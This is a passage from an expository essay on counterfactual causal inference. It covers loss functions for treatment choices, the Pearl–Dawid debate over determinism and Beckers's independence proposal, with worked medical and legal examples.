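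Suppose we penalise a doctor for each patient she treats who would have survived anyway. This penalty is counterfactual, but it depends only on the outcome without treatment, and a trial shows how many people survive without treatment. An extra penalty for killing a patient isn't additive, because it applies only when the patient dies with the treatment and would have lived without it.

With only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some loss that depends only on actual outcomes. Penalising the doctor for unnecessary treatment, for instance, leads to the same choices as giving her a bonus for each untreated patient who survives. So when the choice is whether to treat, a counterfactual utility either leads to the same choices as a utility based on actual outcomes, or depends on information that a trial can't always provide.

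With three or more options, additive losses can lead to different choices than losses based only on actual outcomes. Koch and Imai imagine a judge who can release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. Suppose she regrets needless detention more than needless supervision. Her choice between the two can then depend on how many similar defendants would commit no crime if released without supervision. A loss based only on actual outcomes can't take that number into account when comparing detention with supervision. The judge can estimate the number from data on each option separately.

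### Choosing the weight and the default

Whether a high weight on harm seems reasonable depends on the situation. Koch and colleagues apply the Russian roulette figures to a judge who must decide whether to require cash bail, which may keep a defendant in jail. Without bail, 83 per cent of defendants would avoid rearrest before trial, and with it 86 per cent would. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably decide against bail because she thinks the state should be especially careful not to cause harm by coercion. Fewer people would call her choice absurd, although the calculation is the same as for the two guns.

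We also have to decide which option is the default. Applying the weight w to deaths caused by giving the drug makes going without it the default. Suppose the drug is already standard care for Mueller and Pearl's men, and a doctor is thinking of stopping it for all of them. Stopping it would kill 490 of every 1,000 men and save 210, so no weight of 1 or more on the deaths caused by stopping could justify it. A doctor with a weight of 3 would therefore keep all the men on the drug if it was standard care but refuse to introduce it if it was new, even though its effects on them are the same in both cases.

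Supporters of a higher weight often appeal to the medical principle "first, do no harm". *The Application Matters* questions whether the principle supports them. The principle isn't part of the Hippocratic Oath, and one historian traces it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Doctors who took it literally would have to withhold almost every effective treatment. A Hippocratic text does tell physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm", but Mikhaeil interprets this as a commitment to each patient and to the standards of the profession, not as a formula for weighing deaths.

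Sarvet and Stensrud point out that modern medical ethics also forbids imposing *risks* of harm, and that its standard for doctors is due care. If trials show that a new treatment is as good on average as the old one, a doctor who uses it can meet this standard, even if it kills some patients whom the old one would have saved. On this interpretation, "do no harm" means not giving a patient a treatment that makes similar patients worse off on average, which we can check with a trial.

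*The Application Matters* argues that patients should help weigh the risks and benefits of a treatment, because the right balance depends on their values. A doctor could then tell each patient what the evidence shows and let them decide whether dying from the treatment would be worse than dying from the illness. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for everyone can't do this, so it has to choose a single weighting of the two kinds of death for people who may disagree about it.

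## Is there an answer at all if the outcome was partly a matter of chance?

In both of Pearl's models of Joe's trial, Joe would definitely have lived or definitely have died without the treatment. The response types are defined the same way, since someone who "dies only if treated" has one fixed outcome under each option. But Joe's survival may have depended partly on real chance, meaning that nothing about him or his circumstances settled it in advance. In that case, there may be no fact about whether he would have lived without the treatment.

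### Why Pearl assumes determinism

Pearl takes his view of chance from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It has three parts:

1. Every outcome has causes that completely determine it, although we may not be able to see them all.
2. Probabilities express our ignorance of those causes. If half of all treated patients die, then half had causes that lead to death, and we couldn't tell which half.
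3. A unit is one full setting of the causes, so it has one definite outcome under each treatment.

Pearl (2000) points out in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* that once the unseen causes, or noise terms, are fixed, a yes-or-no outcome can depend on a yes-or-no treatment in only four ways, called response types.

He gives three reasons for preferring this view to the view that nature's laws are themselves random. It is more general, because a deterministic equation with a random input can imitate any random mechanism. It also matches how people think, since the few quantum experiments that conflict with it strike almost everyone as strange. He also argues that we can't define "the probability that one event happened because of another" unless outcomes are determined. Others assume determinism for convenience, and Barbero (2026) notes in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning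 under indeterministic causal laws* that philosophers sometimes do so deliberately to avoid technical complications.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. If every treated patient has a 50 per cent chance of dying, we can add a noise term U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and write that the patient dies if U is below 0.5. This equation gives the right death rate, but U may not stand for anything in the patient's body or surroundings. Many other equations give the same death rate, and as Joe's trial shows, they can give opposite answers about the same person.

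### Dawid's objection

Dawid (2000) points out in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* that we never see what would have happened otherwise. No data can therefore show how a person's potential outcomes are related, so any conclusion that depends on this relation requires an assumption we can't check.

Twenty years later, Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, illustrated the problem with headaches. The average difference between their length with and without aspirin doesn't depend on how the outcomes are paired, but the average ratio does. Suppose headaches last 2 or 4 hours without aspirin and 1 or 2 hours with it, each equally often. Aspirin may halve every headache, which gives an average ratio of 0.5. Or it may cut the 4-hour headaches to 1 hour and leave the 2-hour headaches unchanged, for an average ratio of 0.625. Either way, aspirin shortens headaches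 by 1.5 hours on average.

Dawid also rejects determinism as a foundation for causal inference. In a passage quoted in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025), he and Vanessa Didelez argue that if noise terms describe real features of a person, then someone who measured them all could predict that person's response without error. They think it odd to base a general theory of causality on such a strong claim.

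Dawid argues that decisions don't require individual counterfactuals, and *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* applies this point to choosing treatments. Someone deciding whether to take a pill for a headache needs only the distribution of outcomes with the pill and the distribution without it. The choice is the same even if chance affects the headache after they swallow the pill.

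But Joe's family isn't choosing a treatment. Dawid accepts that questions about the causes of a known outcome can be important, but on Beckers's reading, he considers them meaningless when no realistic deterministic model exists.

### Pearl's reply

Dawid called potential outcomes "fatalistic" because they seem to treat each person's reaction to a treatment as fixed in advance. In a response printed alongside Dawid's article, Pearl says this is true only if a unit is just a person's identity. If a unit includes everything that might affect the reaction, before and after the treatment, Joe's death is not determined by who he is and might depend on whether he catches an infection the day after treatment.

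This answers the charge of fatalism, but it makes the noise terms harder to hold fixed. If the treatment weakened Joe's immune system, he might not have caught the infection without the treatment. The infection then belongs in the model as an effect of the treatment, and only what the model still leaves unexplained can count as noise.

Pearl also argues that counterfactuals are as scientific as Ohm's law. If a resistor carries 2 amps at 10 volts, the law implies that the voltage would have been 15 if the current had been 3 amps. Nobody can run both currents through the resistor at once, yet engineers don't regard the claim as metaphysical. They can test it by changing the current later, because the resistor stays the same. Testing a patient's counterfactual this way requires the persistence assumption behind Pearl's follow-up to Joe's trial.

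He then presents Dawid with a dilemma. If a conclusion about what would have happened has no practical consequences, basing it on a wrong assumption does no harm. If the conclusion does have consequences, we can test the assumption by checking whether decisions based on it turn out well.

The second half of this argument doesn't hold for every decision. A court's order that a manufacturer compensate Joe's family has large consequences, but later events may never reveal whether he would have lived. Pearl is right, though, that Dawid went too far in denying that data can ever count against an assumption about unobserved outcomes, since a trial and patient records can together refute monotonicity.

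The rest of their disagreement is about what a theory may contain. Pearl thinks we should ask only questions that evidence can answer, but may use any concepts that help us answer them. He accuses Dawid of also banning concepts that can't be observed directly, which he compares to banning negative numbers because nobody can observe one on its own. He adds that Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky better than the Greeks without any picture of how it worked, but the Greeks, who had wild theories about tubes of fire, went on to measure the size of the Earth.

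This is a good defence of determinism as a tool, but it doesn't show that determinism is true. Pearl observes that only quantum phenomena conflict with determinism. However, a theory in which patients' outcomes are partly random would fit the same medical data.

### Chance and differences between people

Pearl's framework can allow for real chance. In *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013), a chapter of *Causality*, he replaces the deterministic equations with probabilities. We still use the evidence to update our beliefs about the person, but each setting of the noise terms now gives a probability of living or dying instead of one definite outcome.

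He warns against skipping the noise terms and giving each person the population's probabilities. That would mean assuming:

P(y | x, u) = P(y | x)

In words, given the treatment x, nothing else about the unit u affects its chances. Pearl thinks this may be reasonable in quantum physics, where a unit is a particular experimental set-up, but it isn't reasonable for people, who can differ a great deal.

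Joe's trial shows how much this matters. Suppose that chance affects every patient's survival, and that a patient's luck with the treatment is unrelated to his luck without it. Here are three populations in which half of each arm would die:

| Population | Chance of dying if treated | Chance of dying if untreated | Probability that Joe would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 50% | 50% | 50% |
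| Half are frail, half are robust | Frail 90%, robust 10% | Frail 90%, robust 10% | 18% |
| Half are sensitive to the drug, half need it | Sensitive 90%, needy 10% | Sensitive 10%, needy 90% | 82% |

In the second population, Joe's death makes it 90 per cent likely that he was frail. Frail patients have a 10 per cent chance of living untreated and robust patients have a 90 per cent chance, so the probability that Joe would have lived untreated is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In the third population, his death makes it 90 per cent likely that he was sensitive to the drug, and the same calculation gives 0.82.

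Allowing for chance therefore doesn't remove the differences between people. If we used the population's 50 per cent for Joe, we would be assuming that he lived in the first population, which we can't learn from the trial.

### When no deterministic model exists

Beckers seeks a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. He wants every variable in a model to stand for something real, as Dawid does, but he thinks, like Pearl, that counterfactual questions have answers in general. He begins by arguing that a deterministic model made only of real variables doesn't always exist, even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level.

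For example, suppose a disease has three stages and patients differ in no other way. Patients at stage 1 recover, those at stage 2 survive with a disability, and those at stage 3 die. A hospital records only whether the disease is early (stage 1) or advanced (stage 2 or 3). Its model can't predict which advanced patients will die, so it can give only a probability of death for each.

Pearl would add a noise term that separates the two advanced stages. But Beckers requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible, so the noise term would also need at least two values among early patients. Early patients are all in exactly the same state, so the term would mark a difference that doesn't exist.

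We could record the stage of the disease. Beckers expects this reply and answers that nobody has given a non-circular rule for choosing the right variables. That is a fair point about models in general, but it doesn't help with an individual patient. If a treatment for this disease has no effect, a treated patient at stage 3 who died would certainly have died without it. The hospital's model can't represent that fact because its categories are too broad. So the argument shows that determinism can fail at a chosen level of description, but not that the patient himself had no definite outcome.

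Beckers considers answering questions about the broad categories by going down to the detailed ones, and thinks the idea is worth pursuing. But he sees three obstacles:

- There may be no deterministic causal model at the detailed level either. Some philosophers think that causation doesn't exist at all in fundamental physics.
- Many concepts, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into detailed terms.
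- An intervention on a broad category is ambiguous. "Give him the advanced disease" could mean stage 2 or stage 3.

A patient's death is usually more clear-cut than a civil war, so the second obstacle is more serious for social science than for Joe.

### Making the potential outcomes independent

When chance remains, Beckers proposes first making the model causally complete by including every real cause of the outcome, then treating the potential outcomes that remain uncertain as independent of one another.

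If the treatment is the only cause, and the death rate is p among treated patients and q among untreated ones, then a treated patient who died would have had a probability of 1 − q of living without the treatment. His death doesn't change that probability, because it shows only how chance turned out under the treatment he received.

In Joe's trial q is 1/2, so the answer is 1/2, and each response type's share is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Pearl's approach allows any answer from 0 to 1, and Beckers's rule selects one of the models that Pearl allows. Beckers argues that the other models link the two outcomes, and that nothing in the world could produce that link if every real cause is already in the model. He doesn't claim that evidence has ruled those models out.

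If there are other causes, we average 1 − q over our beliefs about them, as in the table of three populations. The rule also holds fixed anything the change would not have affected, so in the coin example from the first section, calling tails would have won even if the toss was truly random. In the die game, someone who knows whether the guess affects the roll gets the right answer for either dealer without choosing a coupling separately.

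Beckers sets the probability of the actual outcome to 1 as long as its causes stay the same. If we redrew every chance event instead, we would wrongly conclude that a patient who took the treatment and died might have lived if he had taken it.

In 2024, Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern proposed a different method, which Beckers proves always gives the same answers as his. As Beckers describes it, they keep Pearl's deterministic models but allow only those in which a variable's responses to different settings of its causes are independent. All the models that meet this condition give the same counterfactual probabilities, so we need to build only one. Like Beckers, they think this independence assumption is most appropriate when the model includes all the causes and we can observe them.

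Dawid himself had suggested something very similar in his 2000 article. He briefly considered a model that includes every relevant feature of a person, and proposed treating the outcomes in different hypothetical worlds as independent given those features. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. These proposals also undermine Pearl's third reason for determinism, since they define the probability of necessity without requiring outcomes to be determined.

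### What kind of answer is 50 per cent?

For Pearl, a probability of 1/2 that Joe would have lived means that there is a fact about whether he would have lived, but we don't know it. If instead the model is complete and the outcome was partly a matter of chance, no further investigation could improve on 1/2. The most we could tell his family is that he would have had an even chance.

Philosophers have debated a version of this question for decades. According to the principle of conditional excluded middle, either "Joe would have lived without the treatment" or "Joe would have died without it" must be true. Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle and David Lewis rejected it. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, Lin (2024) first defends the principle by pointing to the success of the potential-outcomes framework, which economists used in work that won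 a Nobel Prize. Lin then challenges this defence with a revised version of the framework. If a version with weaker assumptions works just as well, the framework's success may not show that all its assumptions are true.

Two of Beckers's own proposals disagree about the probability that an untreated patient who lived would, if treated, both have died and have lived. The newer one gives zero, because the two outcomes contradict each other. The earlier one gives p(1 − p), or 1/4 in Joe's trial, because it treats them as separate statements about the patient's chances and multiplies their probabilities. The proposals agree on the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, so the difference wouldn't affect Joe's family.

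### When is a model complete?

The independence rule depends entirely on completeness, which is easiest to establish for things that people have built. Beckers, following Galhotra and Halpern, gives computer programs and manufacturing processes as examples. The designers of a slot machine can list everything that influences its result.

Even then, we have to decide what counts as chance. Beckers applies his approach to language models and leaves out the random number generator as an implementation detail, although the generator is deterministic. Leaving it out makes sense if we want to know how the model tends to respond to a different prompt, but not if we want to rerun a reply with the same random numbers.

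Nobody can list everything that affects whether a patient survives. When we apply the rule to an incomplete model, we treat unmeasured differences between people as chance. In the second population in the table, an analyst who didn't know about frailty would tell Joe's family that he would have had a 50 per cent chance of surviving without treatment, when the correct figure was 18 per cent. In the third, the same analyst would understate the case against the drug.

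We can sometimes tell from the data that a cause is missing. Beckers discusses an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which a cue ball strikes two balls that lie at equal angles from opposite pockets. If we record only that a collision occurred, knowing whether one ball went into its pocket still helps us predict whether the other did, so we must have left something out, such as the exact momentum of the cue ball. A similar pattern between two recorded outcomes, such as a patient's kidney failure and his death, could suggest an unrecorded cause. But no pattern in the data can show a link between whether he would die with the treatment and whether he would die without it.

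Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil go further than Beckers. In their Russian roulette example, they treat the outcomes with the two guns as independent whether the spin is truly random or we just don't know what determines it. This is plausible for two guns spun separately, but much less so for a patient, because the same body would have gone through either option, and whatever we don't know about it could affect both outcomes.

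When we doubt that a model is complete, we can still use the bounds from trials and patient records. They don't require independence, and they remain valid if outcomes are partly random. In the drug lawsuit, for example, every user's chance of dying without the drug must have been zero, so the probability that Mr. A would have survived without it is still 100 per cent.

### Does chaos put individual answers out of reach?

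Chaos provides another argument against individual answers, even if nothing happens by real chance. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon move very differently, and weather forecasts become useless after a short time for the same reason.

People's lives may also depend partly on chance. Education raises income on average, but some people left university, founded a company and became rich, and nobody could have reliably picked them out beforehand. Some argue that if social scientists can't predict what will happen to a person, they can't work out what would have happened otherwise, and should stick to average effects.

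Chaos limits what we can know about a counterfactual outcome, but there can still be a definite answer. A double pendulum follows deterministic laws, so there is a fact about where it would have been if someone had released it a millimetre to the left. Quantum chance could in principle make such answers indefinite, since chaos can magnify very small events. But by the time quantum effects have grown large enough to affect a person's income, our ignorance of that person's circumstances has probably already made the answer very uncertain.

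The argument also assumes that explaining an outcome is as hard as predicting it. Nobody could have predicted Mr. A's death, yet its cause could still be identified from the figures in the lawsuit. Similarly, we can update a model of a person's life on what happened without having an exact equation for that life. We can then report the remaining uncertainty as a probability, without deciding how much of it is ignorance and how much is chance.

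Chaos affects what we can hold fixed. If a change would have disturbed a chaotic process, the details of what actually happened are a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a graduate earns a high salary because of her talent and because she happened to sit next to her future employer on a train. If we ask what she would have earned without going to university, we can assume that she would have been just as talented, but not that she would have caught the same train.
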